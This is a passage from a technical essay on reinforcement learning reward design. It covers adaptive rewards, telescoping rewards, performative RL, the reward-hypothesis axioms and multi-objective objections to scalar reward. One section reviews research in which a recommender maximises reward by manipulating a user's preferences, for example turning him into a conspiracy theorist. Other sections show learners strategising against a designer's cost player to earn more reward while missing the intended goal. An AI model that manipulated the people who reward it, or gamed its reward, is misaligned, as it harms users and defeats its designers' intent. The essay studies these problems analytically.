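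In *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024) extend policy regret to environments with many states. They again find that an opponent with unlimited memory can make low policy regret impossible, but they obtain policy regret of order √T if the opponent has a short memory, keeps the same rule throughout, and responds similarly to similar policies.

They also connect policy regret to Stackelberg games, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other gives its best response. The program at 35 percent is in effect the first player, since it commits to a share and the cost player responds with the slope of f at that share. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that, under mild assumptions, a planner can secure almost its Stackelberg payoff against any opponent with vanishing regret.

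Replacing follow-the-leader with another low-regret cost player would therefore not protect the designer. The theorem of Deng and colleagues covers games with finitely many actions, but in the teacher's example we can show this directly. Against a steady share x, the cost player's best choice is the slope λ\* = 2(x − 0.7), and any other λ reduces its payoff by (λ − λ\*)²/4. If the cost player's average regret vanishes, λ must be close to λ\* in almost every round. The program can therefore earn about 0.245 per round against any such player.

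Another result by Deng and colleagues seems to contradict this. They prove that in a constant-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, a planner can't do better than the ordinary value of the game. The convex MDP game is zero-sum, and in the teacher's example its value is zero. But the learner receives only −λ · d, which omits the term f\*(λ) from the game's payoff. That term is constant within a round but changes between rounds with the learner's behaviour, so the planner can exploit its omission. A designer can remove this incentive by putting the term back.

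Deng and colleagues also show that a planner can sometimes earn more than its Stackelberg payoff against an opponent that favours whichever action has done best so far. The plan that postpones new problems to the second half of training does this against the follow-the-leader cost player, earning 0.39 instead of 0.245.

*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) gives some support to the defence that such plans are too hard to find in realistic environments. It proves that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always come close to the best plan against a broad class of known learners in games that are not zero-sum, even if the planner may randomise in every round. But this result concerns nearly optimal plans in the hardest games, and an agent can undermine a designer's goal with a much cruder plan, such as holding one number steady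 in the teacher's example.

### When the reward responds to the deployed policy

Performative reinforcement learning studies environments that change in response to the agent's policy. For example, a recommender system may change what its users like, and pedestrians may behave differently once self-driving cars are common. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) introduced the framework and defined two kinds of solution. A policy is performatively stable if, in the environment it produces, no other policy would get more reward. A policy is performatively optimal if it gets the most reward when each policy is evaluated in the environment it produces.

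Their example has one state and two actions. If the agent plays action a with probability θ, then a earns ½ − εθ and b earns ½ + εθ, for some small positive ε. Always playing b is stable, because both actions then earn ½ and the agent has no reason to change. But with ε = 0.2, an agent that plays a a quarter of the time earns 0.45 from a and 0.55 from b, or 0.525 on average. This policy is optimal but not stable, because b earns more than a, so an agent that took the rewards as given would switch to b.

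The teacher's example has the same structure if the program keeps its share steady. The stable share is 70 percent, where both actions earn zero, and the share that earns the most reward is 35 percent. Mandal and colleagues treat the reward as the real objective, so a stable policy that earns less is a compromise. In the convex MDP construction, by contrast, the designer wants the stable policy, and the one that earns the most reward is a failure. If the adaptive reward correctly expressed the teacher's task, 35 percent would be the right answer.

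The standard method in performative reinforcement learning is also similar to the convex MDP algorithm. Mandal and colleagues repeatedly retrain the agent on the environment its last policy produced, treating it as fixed. They prove that this converges to a stable policy if the environment responds smoothly and the objective includes a strong enough penalty on concentrated occupancy measures. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) extends the method to a class of larger environments and bounds the distance between stable and optimal policies.

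More recently, Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, uses low-regret learning to find a stable mixture of policies without assuming that the reward responds smoothly or in any other particular way. Some gap in stability may remain if the environment's transitions also respond, but the bound on that gap falls to zero when transitions are fixed, as they are in a convex MDP. The stability test compares the mixture with an alternative policy without accounting for how that policy would change the environment. Ordinary regret has the same restriction, which is why low-regret learning leads to stability.

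Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, present an algorithm that does account for the learner's effect on its environment. They note that earlier methods all aimed at stable policies, although stability is neither necessary nor sufficient for optimality. Their algorithm tries slightly different policies, measures the reward each one gets in the environment it produces, and moves toward higher reward. They prove that it finds a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time if the environment responds smoothly and a bonus for randomising is strong enough to outweigh that response.

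This matters for the reply that a learner can ignore its effect on later rewards. If a designer used this kind of learner with a cost player that responded to its current policy, the learner would look for the share that earns the most, which is 35 percent, leaving aside the bonus for randomising. So whether a reward maximiser reaches the teacher's goal depends on which kind the designer chooses, and the theorem requires the kind that performative reinforcement learning regards as second best.

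### Agents that influence the people who reward them

The same incentive arises when a person's preferences replace the cost player. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a system whose actions can change the reward function of the person it serves. In one example, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes this at first and gives a reward of −100. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he gives +100. If the system maximises the sum of the rewards Bob gives at each moment and looks more than two steps ahead, its best policy is to always show him conspiracy theories.

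Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple class of such environments. A system with a long enough horizon has an incentive to change the person if the long-run average reward after the change is higher than any it can earn without it. Shortening the horizon often helps, as it does in the convex MDP construction when each round is a separate problem. But it is not a complete solution, because a system that considers only the next click has an incentive to show clickbait, while one with a longer horizon would take into account that clickbait loses the user's trust.

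The convex MDP construction avoids the clickbait problem because the reward stays fixed while the learner solves each round. Designers can't keep a user from changing while the agent learns. A far-sighted agent would therefore have more opportunity to influence its own reward under the rewards that Silver and Sutton propose, which adapt to a user over time, than an ordinary learner has against the cost player.

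Related work examines which party plans ahead and how to limit the effects. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026) models a regulator that infers an agent's type from its behaviour and then chooses which incentive to offer. The agent can imitate another type, at some loss to itself, to get better offers later. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) studies how far ahead a user must plan to steer an algorithm that learns from their engagement. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how much a system may shift a person's preferences, in a single step and in total.

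It is unclear which of Bob's two reward functions should count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for such cases and find that each either risks unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious to be useful. They add that including the person's current reward function in the state does not settle the question, because someone still has to decide which reward function to use to evaluate each step. The teacher doesn't face this difficulty, because the target of 70 percent stays the same however the program behaves. The teacher can therefore tell that a share of 35 percent is a failure even though it earns more reward.

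## Whether adding memory to the state yields a fixed reward

A defender of scalar reward can answer these objections by saying that the state was too small. State augmentation adds a record of the past to the state. If the state includes how many problems the teacher's program has set and what share x of them were new, then the reward for a new problem is always 1.4 − 2x, a fixed function of the state. Any adaptive reward computed from stored numbers becomes a fixed reward when those numbers are added to the state.

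Adding memory to the state makes the reward fixed, but the reward still doesn't express the teacher's goal. The program that maximises it over the long run is the far-sighted one that holds its share of new problems at 35 percent. To express the goal, the designer needs a different reward that uses the same memory and whose total ranks programs in the same order as f.

### A reward that adds up to the goal

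Such a reward exists. What follows is a calculation from the formulas of the convex MDP game, not a published theorem about convex MDPs, though the device behind it is well known. After round k, pay the learner

$$R_k = -\big[\,k\,f(\bar d^{\,k}) - (k-1)\,f(\bar d^{\,k-1})\big],$$

where d̄ᵏ is the average of the first k occupancy measures. When we add up the rounds, each term cancels against its neighbour (the sum "telescopes"), and only the last one survives:

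$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k = -K f(\bar d^{\,K}).$$

For any fixed number of rounds, the program with the highest total is therefore the one whose final average has the lowest f. If the teacher's program opens with a new problem, it earns −0.09. Revision in round 2 then brings the share to 50 percent and earns 0.01, while another new problem would earn −0.09. The order of play no longer affects the total, as four ten-round programs show:

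| Program | Final share of new problems | Total of the cost player's rewards | Total of the telescoping rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven rounds of new problems, then three of revision | 70% | −3.60 | 0 |
| Three rounds of revision, then seven of new problems | 70% | 3.77 | 0 |
| Nine rounds of revision, then one of new problems | 10% | 1.40 | −3.60 |
| Revision throughout | 0% | 0 | −4.90 |

The telescoping reward is closely related to the cost player's. In round k the average moves a fraction 1/k of the way from d̄ᵏ⁻¹ towards the new occupancy measure dᵏ. If k is large this is a small step, so f changes by about its slope times the step. Write λᵏ for the slope ∇f(d̄ᵏ⁻¹), which is the follow-the-leader cost vector. Then

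$$R_k \;\approx\; -f(\bar d^{\,k-1}) - \lambda^k\cdot(d^k - \bar d^{\,k-1}) \;=\; -\lambda^k\cdot d^k + \big[\lambda^k\cdot \bar d^{\,k-1} - f(\bar d^{\,k-1})\big].$$

The expression in square brackets is the conjugate f\*(λᵏ), because the tangent with slope λᵏ touches f at d̄ᵏ⁻¹. So

$$R_k \approx -\lambda^k\cdot d^k + f^*(\lambda^k).$$

The first term is the cost player's reward. The second is an offset, the part of the game's payoff that Zahavy and colleagues leave out of the policy player's reward. In the teacher's example, the approximate reward exceeds the exact reward by (dᵏ − d̄ᵏ⁻¹)²/k, which averages less than 0.01 per round over a thousand rounds.

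Restoring the offset changes the result for a learner that plans ahead. Suppose the program holds its share of new problems at c. Then λ = 2(c − 0.7), and the conjugate is f\*(λ) = 0.7λ + λ²/4, so the long-run payoff per round is

$$-2c(c-0.7) + 1.4(c-0.7) + (c-0.7)^2 \;=\; -(c-0.7)^2.$$

This is highest at c = 0.7. Holding the share at 35 percent used to earn 0.245 per round and now earns −0.1225. Saving all the new problems for the second half of training used to earn about 0.39 and now earns −0.04, which is −f at the final share of 50 percent. For any smooth convex goal, a learner that keeps a steady occupancy measure d likewise receives exactly −f(d) per round, so planning ahead no longer leads it away from the goal.

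### Published versions of the device

Schröer and Katoen (2026), in *Highly Incremental*, use telescoping rewards to analyse randomised computer programs. Wherever a program collects a reward a, they replace it with f(τ + a) − f(τ), where τ is the total so far, and then add a to τ. They prove that the expected total of the new rewards equals the expected value of f applied to the original total. In one example, a web server retries a one-second database call that succeeds half the time, so the expected running time is 2 seconds. With f(x) = x², the rewards for successive seconds are 1, 3, 5 and so on. Their expected total is 6, so the variance of the running time is 6 − 2² = 2. If the server first spends half a second setting up a cache that raises the success rate to two thirds, the expected time is still 2 seconds but the variance falls to 0.75.

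Schröer and Katoen also prove that the running total is unnecessary when f is linear. Linearity also separates goals that have a fixed reward on the original state from those that don't. Their method extends to several totals at once, as with a cloud bill that depends on running time multiplied by memory use. But their theorem assumes that rewards are never negative and that f never decreases, and their programs contain no choices. They leave programs with choices for future work and warn that the added counter causes complications there.

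Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, study agents that choose their actions. They add a "stock" to the state, which records the rewards collected so far plus a starting value set by the designer. Without discounting, their reward for each step is the change in a function of the stock, f(stock). To ask for seven new problems out of ten, the teacher can start the stock at −7, add 1 for each new problem, and set f(stock) = −stock². The first new problem then earns 49 − 36 = 13. An eighth would raise the stock from 0 to 1 and earn −1. Seven new problems and three revision problems earn 49 in total, in any order. The researchers note that Keramati and Gutkin had arrived at the same kind of reward in a 2011 model of how animals keep quantities such as hunger near a set point.

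With discounting, the method requires f to keep its shape when all its inputs are multiplied by the discount factor. Over an infinite horizon, the proof also requires f to have bounded slope. Absolute distance from a target meets both conditions, but the proof covers squared distance only for runs of limited length. The team also trained a neural network that takes the stock as an input. In the video game Pong, a single trained agent could reach different final scores depending on the starting stock.

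For goals with budgets or quotas, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues add the Lagrange multipliers to the state. During training they sample many multiplier values and hold each one constant, so the agent learns the best policy for each value. The multipliers change only when the agent is in use. If it has spent too little time at a monitored site, that site's multiplier rises until the agent switches to a policy that goes there. Each multiplier thus serves as a memory of how far the agent has fallen short. The agent never settles on one policy, but the researchers prove that it meets every quota with probability one and earns nearly the best possible main reward. In a simulation with four regions that needed 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent of the agent's time, all 100 test runs met all four quotas.

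Their reward already contains the offset. For a single constraint that the agent exceeds by g in some step, the reward includes λg, and the multiplier then changes from λ to λ′ = λ − ηg, where η is a step size. Squaring the update shows that

$$\lambda g = \frac{\lambda^2 - \lambda'^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta g^2}{2}.$$

The first term telescopes, so if λ starts at 0, the rewards for the constraint add up to minus the square of the final multiplier divided by 2η, plus a term that is small when η is small. Because the multiplier can't fall below zero, this expression is an upper bound on the sum. An agent that planned around the multiplier would gain little from letting a deficit build up, because a large final multiplier would lower its total reward. This too is a calculation from the published update rule. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues do not train an agent to plan around the multiplier.

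In *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) add the total constraint violation so far, z, to the state and plan over this enlarged state. They give the agent its main reward plus Φ(z) − Φ(z′), where z′ is the total violation after the action. The function Φ is zero while the agent is within its budget, then rises quadratically, and beyond a certain point rises linearly. They chose the linear part because a quadratic would make a single step's reward grow without limit as violations accumulated.

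They claim this design has an advantage because the reward stays fixed. When a multiplier keeps changing the reward, the agent's estimates of long-run value also change, which weakens the guarantees. For the broad class of environments they study, the best previous efficient algorithms had regret and violations that grew as T^(2/3) over T steps. Their algorithm achieves √T, the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, this reduces both from 10,000 to 1,000. Adding memory to the state therefore keeps the reward fixed and, for constrained problems, can also outperform the adaptive reward it replaces.

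### The price of the memory

The added memory can be very large. Schröer and Katoen give the extreme case of a process with one state that earns a reward of 1 at every step. Adding the running total to the state creates infinitely many states, and the process never visits the same one twice.

For a convex goal, the record is a visit count for every state-action pair. The teacher's program has only two actions, so there are k + 1 possible records after k problems, and 66 in total over a run of ten problems. The number grows quickly with the size of the environment. With ten state-action pairs, there are up to 4.3 trillion possible records after 100 steps, although the environment's transition rules will exclude some.

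Many goals require much less memory. Exploring states evenly requires a count for each state but not for each action, and a single budget requires only one number. Yu and colleagues store that number on a grid whose spacing shrinks as 1/√T, so it can take about 4T^(3/2) values, or four million for a run of 10,000 steps. Their planning time grows as T^(5/2). The number of samples needed doesn't grow in the same way, because the agent can compute exactly how its own record will change after each action and has to learn only the original environment.

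The cost player avoids this drawback. It also keeps the record, but in the designer's algorithm rather than in the state, so the learner faces an ordinary problem on the original states in every round. In exchange, the designer gives up a reward whose total is meaningful.

### What a coin toss should be worth

Even unlimited memory has a limit if it lasts for only one trial, meaning one run of the agent from start to finish. Let the designer assign any total reward to each possible history of a trial, however intricate. Now let the agent toss a fair coin at the start and follow one policy after heads and another after tails. Half of its trials are then trials of the first policy and half are trials of the second, so its expected reward is

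$$V(\text{coin toss}) = \tfrac12 V(\text{first policy}) + \tfrac12 V(\text{second policy}).$$

This lies between the two, or equals both if they are the same.

The coin toss ranks differently under the teacher's goal. "Always a" has f = 0.09 and "always b" has f = 0.49. A program that tosses a coin between them sets new problems half the time on average, so its score is (0.5 − 0.7)² = 0.04, which is better than either program's score. No reward defined on the history of a single trial can therefore express this goal, whatever the program stores in memory during the trial.

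The adaptive reward succeeds because its memory spans trials. After a trial of only new problems, the recorded share of new problems is 100 percent, so revision earns more reward in the next trial. The telescoping reward works for the same reason. It is fixed, but it is defined on a single history that contains every trial, and its total depends on the average over all of them.

Extending the memory only moves the problem up to the level of whole training runs. Suppose the teacher's program tosses one coin at the start of training and, depending on how it lands, plays "always a" in every trial or "always b" in every trial. The telescoping reward gives this plan an expected score equivalent to f = 0.29, halfway between 0.09 and 0.49. That is right if the teacher will train one program and must accept the result, but it would be wrong if the teacher trained thousands of programs and cared only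 about their average.

An objective is an expected utility if it scores each possible total separately and then averages the scores. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that no reward on the state and stock can reproduce any other kind of objective. Their planning method, which uses the whole distribution of totals, can handle some of these excluded objectives over limited horizons. One example is an objective that treats every risk of a negative total as equally unacceptable.

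That method does not work for the teacher's goal either. It requires that if one policy does at least as well as another from every starting point, it also does at least as well from a random starting point. Suppose two kinds of pupil are equally likely, and lower scores are better. A policy that sets only new problems for both kinds scores 0.09 with each. A second policy that sets only new problems for one kind and only revision for the other scores 0.09 and 0.49, so it does no better with either kind and worse with one. But across a random pupil, the second policy gives a 50 percent share of new problems and scores 0.04, which is better than the first policy's 0.09.

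The result changes if f applies to what happens in one realised life. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes a convex goal for the expected visit frequencies from the same goal for the frequencies in the trials an agent actually runs. If the teacher scores each run by its own share of new problems and averages the scores, the coin toss between "always a" and "always b" scores 0.29, and the difficulty disappears. A stock starting at −7 expresses this goal.

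The best policy changes too. Over a run of ten problems, a program that chooses each new problem with probability 0.7 scores 0.021 on average, because its share of new problems varies from run to run. A program that counts, and sets exactly seven new problems, scores 0. Under the original reading, the best policy had to randomise and needed no memory within a trial. It now needs memory and gains nothing from randomising, as one would expect of a goal with a fixed reward on an enlarged state.

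The constrained methods make the same change. The guarantees in Calvo-Fullana et al. and Yu et al. concern the constraint in the run that takes place, so a robot's violations in that run can't be offset by what it would have done after a different coin toss.

### Five axioms

The coin-toss argument is an instance of a general theorem. Bowling and colleagues ask what a person's preferences must be like for the reward hypothesis to hold. The preferences rank lotteries, which assign probabilities to possible histories. There are five requirements:

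- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If the first lottery is at least as good as the second, and the second at least as good as the third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
- **Independence.** Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't reverse the preference between them. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin that pays an apple or chocolate to a coin that pays a banana or chocolate.
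- **Continuity.** If one lottery is best, another middling and another worst, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middling one.
- **Temporal γ-indifference.** A shared first event can weaken the preference between two futures but can't reverse it.

The first four are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard account of rational choice under risk. They hold exactly when some utility function u on histories ranks every lottery by its expected value. The theorem says that all five hold exactly when the utility also breaks down into rewards. If t is a single step and h the history that comes after it, there are a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) such that

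$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

The reward is unique apart from its scale. Bowling and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that recovers the reward and discount by having the person choose between pairs of lotteries. They have published a formalisation of the theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

Without the fifth axiom, a reward that depends on the whole history still works. It is the change in utility at each step,

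$$r(t;h) = u(h\cdot t) - u(h),$$

where h·t is history h followed by step t. This is the telescoping reward in its most general form. For the teacher who scores each realised run, setting u(h) to −k f(share of new problems), where k is the length of h, gives back the formula at the start.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, show how such goals relate to others. They start from the same four axioms and add successively stronger requirements. If the past doesn't affect comparisons between futures, utility consists of a reward for each step and a factor that multiplies everything after that step. A stronger condition, additivity, fixes that factor at 1, so utility is the sum of the rewards. The strongest condition is that only the start and end states matter, as in chess or freestyle swimming but not in gymnastics. Utility is then the "potential"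 of the end state minus that of the start state.

The teacher's realised goal fails even the weakest of these requirements on the original state, because whether a new problem is desirable depends on how many came before. Once the state includes that count, the goal meets the strongest requirement, with −k f as the potential. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest adding information about the past to the state when preferences depend on the past.

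Memory can therefore repair a failure of the fifth axiom but not a failure of independence, because independence concerns lotteries over histories, which already contain everything that happened. The teacher's original goal, which applies f to the expected share, violates independence. "Always a" scores 0.09, which is better than the 0.49 for "always b". Mixing each of them half and half with "always a" reverses the preference, because the first mixture is still "always a" and scores 0.09, while the second has a 50 percent share and scores 0.04. The goal satisfies the other three standard axioms. It is complete and transitive because it gives every lottery a score, and continuous because the score changes smoothly with the mixture.

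### Constraints and variance

Hard constraints break continuity as well. Bowling and colleagues illustrate both failures with an agent that makes two left-or-right choices, which gives four possible histories. It should maximise a main reward while keeping the expected value of a second reward at zero or above. As printed, the two illustrations need different payoffs, because the history "right, right" has to satisfy the constraint in the first and violate it in the second. One set of numbers for a delivery robot's routes can make both points:

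| Route | Main reward | Safety reward |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 0 |
| Risky | 3 | −1 |
| Cautious | 1 | 1 |
| Efficient | 2 | 0 |

The robot's owner prefers the plain route to the risky one because the risky route fails the constraint. But a half-and-half mixture of either route with the cautious one satisfies the constraint. The mixture with the risky route earns 2 and the mixture with the plain route earns 1, so the owner's preference reverses, which violates independence.

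The owner ranks the efficient route above the plain one, and the plain one above the risky one. Continuity then requires some mixture of the efficient and risky routes to be exactly as good as the plain route, but no such mixture exists. Any chance of the risky route, however small, makes the expected safety reward negative, so the owner ranks the mixture below the plain route. With no chance of the risky route, the mixture is just the efficient route, which the owner ranks above the plain one.

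Some goals penalise variance. In the example where an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1, Bowling and colleagues attribute the difficulty of expressing such a goal to the fifth axiom. Memory leads the agent to the best policy, but it doesn't give the right ranking of all policies, which their definition of the reward hypothesis requires. Suppose the score is the mean total minus four times its variance. Always choosing 1 scores 0.5 and always choosing 0 scores −0.5. A coin toss between these policies has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5, so it scores −1, below both. No reward on histories can produce that ranking, for the same reason that none can produce the teacher's.

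### Whether the goal or the hypothesis is at fault

A goal that violates independence can be seen as a flawed goal or as one that shows a limit on what rewards can express. Abel and Ho lean towards the second view. They list constrained goals among the goal languages that are more expressive than a reward on the current state, and they treat the axioms as choices that researchers could make differently. Bowling and colleagues neither affirm nor refute the hypothesis as a whole, but they argue against goals that violate independence.

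People usually defend the axiom by imagining that someone has already tossed the coin and hidden the result. In Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's version, you get what you chose if the coin landed tails, and the same thing whatever you chose if it landed heads. Your choice matters only if the coin landed tails, so you may as well choose what you would want in that case.

Bowling and colleagues add a weaker axiom, sequential consistency, which they consider much harder to reject. Under this axiom, the best way to continue from a possible future shouldn't change when that future becomes certain. Independence implies sequential consistency, but constrained goals violate it, and so does the teacher's goal. Before the toss, the teacher prefers the plan "only new problems after heads, only revision after tails", which scores 0.04, to "only new problems either way", which scores 0.09. If the coin then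 lands tails, the program will set only revision, which scores 0.49, so the teacher would rather switch to new problems. To keep to the plan, the teacher has to give weight to the new problems that the program would have set if the coin had landed heads.

When a single program runs only once, a pupil who gets only revision gains nothing from the fact that the coin could have landed heads. This seems a good reason to doubt the goal. On reflection, a teacher would probably score the actual share instead, and that goal satisfies the four standard axioms and has a fixed reward once the program can count.

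The argument is much weaker when the probabilities stand for real proportions. If a company sends out 10,000 delivery robots and the city limits their combined time on a dangerous road, the robots that took the other route exist, so counting them doesn't mean considering hypothetical pasts. The company can reasonably want some robots to use the road heavily and others not at all. Its preferences needn't violate independence if the outcome is defined as the history of the whole fleet. They seem to violate it only because the outcome is defined as the history of a single robot.

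Much of the training that uses convex goals is closer to the fleet than to the single pupil. An exploring agent collects data over many trials, and the coverage of the whole data set is what matters, so an even spread is just as useful if each trial visits only one room. In such cases the breach counts against the version of the hypothesis that requires a reward on one trial's history, but leaves open a version in which the reward depends on all the trials together. The designer can write that reward as −K f, but a robot or program that sees only its own trial cannot compute it.

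## Which multi-objective criticisms an adaptive reward answers

Silver's group and researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, where an agent receives a vector with a separate reward for each objective, disagree about whether scalar reward is enough. Part of the answer depends on whether the average result or a single run matters. A company with a fleet of robots can reasonably care about the fleet's average, while someone who uses one robot once cares about that single run. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew and colleagues argue that weighted sums of objectives miss some good trade-offs, that strict priorities can't be expressed as a scalar, and that a scalar learner can't adapt quickly when priorities change. They add that animals have many drives, and that an agent with a single objective is unsafe and hard to explain.

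Much of the multi-objective case against scalar reward assumes that the weights are fixed. In the published version of their paper, Vamplew and colleagues write that a scalar reward made from several objectives encodes "a single, fixed weighting" of them. An adaptive reward changes the weighting during training, so some of the criticisms may not apply to it.

### Averages and single runs

Suppose an agent follows one of three policies in each run, and the user values whichever of two scores is smaller:

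| Policy | Objective 1 | Objective 2 | Smaller score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With weights w and 1 − w, both at least zero, A earns 10w, B earns 10(1 − w) and C earns 4. Either A or B always earns at least 5, so no weighted sum picks C. (Negative weights would pick it, but they would rank a policy that scored nothing on either objective higher still.)

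Now suppose a cost player tracks the running average of each score and rewards only the objective that lags. It rewards objective 1 in the first round, and the learner chooses A. Objective 2 then lags, so the learner switches to B, which brings the average to (5, 5). If ties go to objective 1, the learner keeps alternating between A and B, and the average returns to (5, 5) every second round. A learner that planned ahead would have no reason to break this pattern, because it earns the highest possible reward, 10, in every round.

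Maximizing the smaller of two expected scores is a convex goal, because expected scores are linear in the occupancy measure and the negative of the smaller of two linear functions is convex. This function has a kink where the scores are equal, so in larger problems a designer would be safer with a cost player that shifts the weights gradually.

If averages matter, the alternating learner achieves 5 and beats C. If every run matters, the mixture is worth 0, because each run scores nothing on one objective, and C is worth 4. The user's criterion therefore has to specify when to apply the utility function u, which here takes the smaller score. If G is the vector of total rewards in a run, the two options are

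$$\text{utility of expected returns: } u\big(\mathbb{E}[G]\big), \qquad \text{expected utility of returns: } \mathbb{E}\big[u(G)\big].$$

*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) recommends using the utility of expected returns for a policy that will run many times, and the expected utility of returns if the balance between objectives within each run matters. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each. A company that processes many videos a day cares about its average power use and delay, whereas a patient goes through a course of treatment only once. The two criteria are equivalent when the utility function u is a weighted sum of the objectives.

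An adaptive reward therefore answers the criticism of weighted sums if the user cares about expected returns and u is concave (so that −u is convex). It doesn't answer the criticism if the user cares about individual runs.

Vamplew and Foale's example shows how much expected utility can differ from the utility of expected returns. An agent first receives (4, 0) or (0, 4) at random, then chooses which of the two to add. If it remembers what it received, it can choose the other and finish with (4, 4) every time, for a utility of 4. Without memory, it finishes with (4, 4) only half the time and otherwise with 8 on one objective and 0 on the other, so its expected utility is 2. But if the agent without memory chooses by tossing a coin, its expected returns are also (4, 4), and the utility of those returns is 4, the same as for the agent with memory.

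A fixed scalar reward can handle single runs if someone keeps a total for each objective and gives the agent the smaller total as its reward at the end. The agent then receives 4 for C and nothing for A or B. In the forum post *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley object that the agent gets no feedback until the run ends, which slows learning. They add that in a random environment the agent needs to see the separate totals anyway, so it might as well use them directly. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, Peng, Tian and Fain (2025) likewise have to include the time and the rewards collected so far in their equation for the best policy.

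The forum post also claims that an agent trained on a ready-made scalar reward can only pursue the expected utility of returns, never the utility of expected returns. The three-policy example shows this is too strong. The claim holds only if the reward for each run depends on that run alone, whereas the cost player bases rewards on a record of many runs.

### Who measures the objectives

The cost player has to measure both objectives to determine which one lags, because the learner's scalar rewards are not enough. With equal weights, for instance, A and B each earn 5, so a series of fives wouldn't show whether objective 1 or objective 2 was behind. The complete system therefore handles a vector, even though the learner receives one number.

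Critics of scalar reward can take this as a concession. In multi-objective learning, the agent also turns a vector into a scalar to choose an action, but it does so internally, after receiving the separate rewards, as the forum post by Vamplew and colleagues explains. With an adaptive reward, the conversion happens outside the agent, which receives only the resulting scalar. Vamplew and colleagues also argue that vectors are the general case, since a scalar is a vector with one entry, while converting a longer vector into a scalar loses information.

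A defender of scalar reward can use the same fact to support it, because the reward hypothesis concerns the signal that the agent receives. Silver and colleagues count everything outside the agent as its environment, including any device that combines measurements. On this view, the vector is one more thing a designer consults when setting rewards, and the learner can still be any standard algorithm. Sutton's position seems to have been firmer. According to the forum post, he said after a 2015 talk on multi-objective learning that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

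Both sides describe the system correctly but disagree about where to draw the boundary of the agent. The defender is right that a scalar signal can train a learner, because the relevant boundary for that claim is the one around the learner. But the critics are right that a scalar can't specify the task, because the cost player needs the separate scores and u to choose its weights.

Silver and his co-authors do not appear to have published a reply to *Scalar reward is not enough*. The most direct challenge came from a reader of the forum post, who asked what multi-objective learning offers beyond the obvious results of splitting a reward into several channels. The reply was that a single suitable reward is very hard to specify, that an agent may be unable to learn the best trade-off from it, and that the agent learns nothing about rewards it isn't receiving. An adaptive reward helps an agent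 learn the trade-off, at least for averages, but someone still has to specify every objective and the utility function.

The cost player does have one practical advantage, which is that a mixture of A and B needs no reward measurements once training is over. Vamplew and Foale point out that an agent whose choices depend on its totals needs someone to keep measuring its rewards after deployment, even when it has stopped learning. This can be expensive. For example, researchers who train robots to fold clothes or handle fluids may calculate rewards using thermal cameras and motion capture, which they would like to remove after training.

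Vamplew and Foale suggest replacing the missing measurements with a learned model of the rewards, but they warn that this can change which policy is best. If the first reward is (4, 0) or (0, 4) at random, the model predicts the average, (2, 2), and the agent can't determine which objective to favour next, so its expected utility falls from 4 to 2. If the agent also has a safe option that always yields (3, 3), it should take that instead. Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend training with the model from the start.

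### Goals that no fixed reward can rank

Skalse and Abate prove exactly which multi-objective goals a fixed reward can express. Take k fixed rewards R₁, …, R_k, and let J_i(π) be the expected discounted return of policy π on R_i. A multi-objective goal is a rule that uses these returns to rank all policies. A fixed reward R expresses the goal if the returns on R produce the same ranking, with the states, actions, transitions, starting distribution and discount factor unchanged. The theorem says that if any fixed reward expresses the goal, then so does a weighted sum

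$$R(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, R_i(s,a).$$

A fixed reward can express a multi-objective goal only if the goal amounts to ranking policies by a weighted sum of their returns on the objectives. Roughly, this is because policies with the same return on every objective must tie, so they must also have the same return under the fixed reward. All these returns are linear in the policy's occupancy measure, and a linear function that stays constant whenever the objective returns do must be a weighted sum of them, plus a constant.

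Skalse and Abate compare the result to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi showed that if a group and its members all follow expected utility theory, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

The three policies illustrate the theorem. The utility of expected returns is 5 for the half-and-half mixture, 4 for C, and 0 for A and B. A weighted sum ranks A and B equally only if it gives both objectives the same weight. If that weight is positive, C comes last, and if it is negative, C ranks above the mixture. More generally, Skalse and Abate show that a fixed reward can rank policies by their smallest return only if the same objective has the lowest return, or ties for the lowest, under every policy. They prove similar results for goals that count how many thresholds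 a policy meets and for goals that maximise one return subject to a limit on another.

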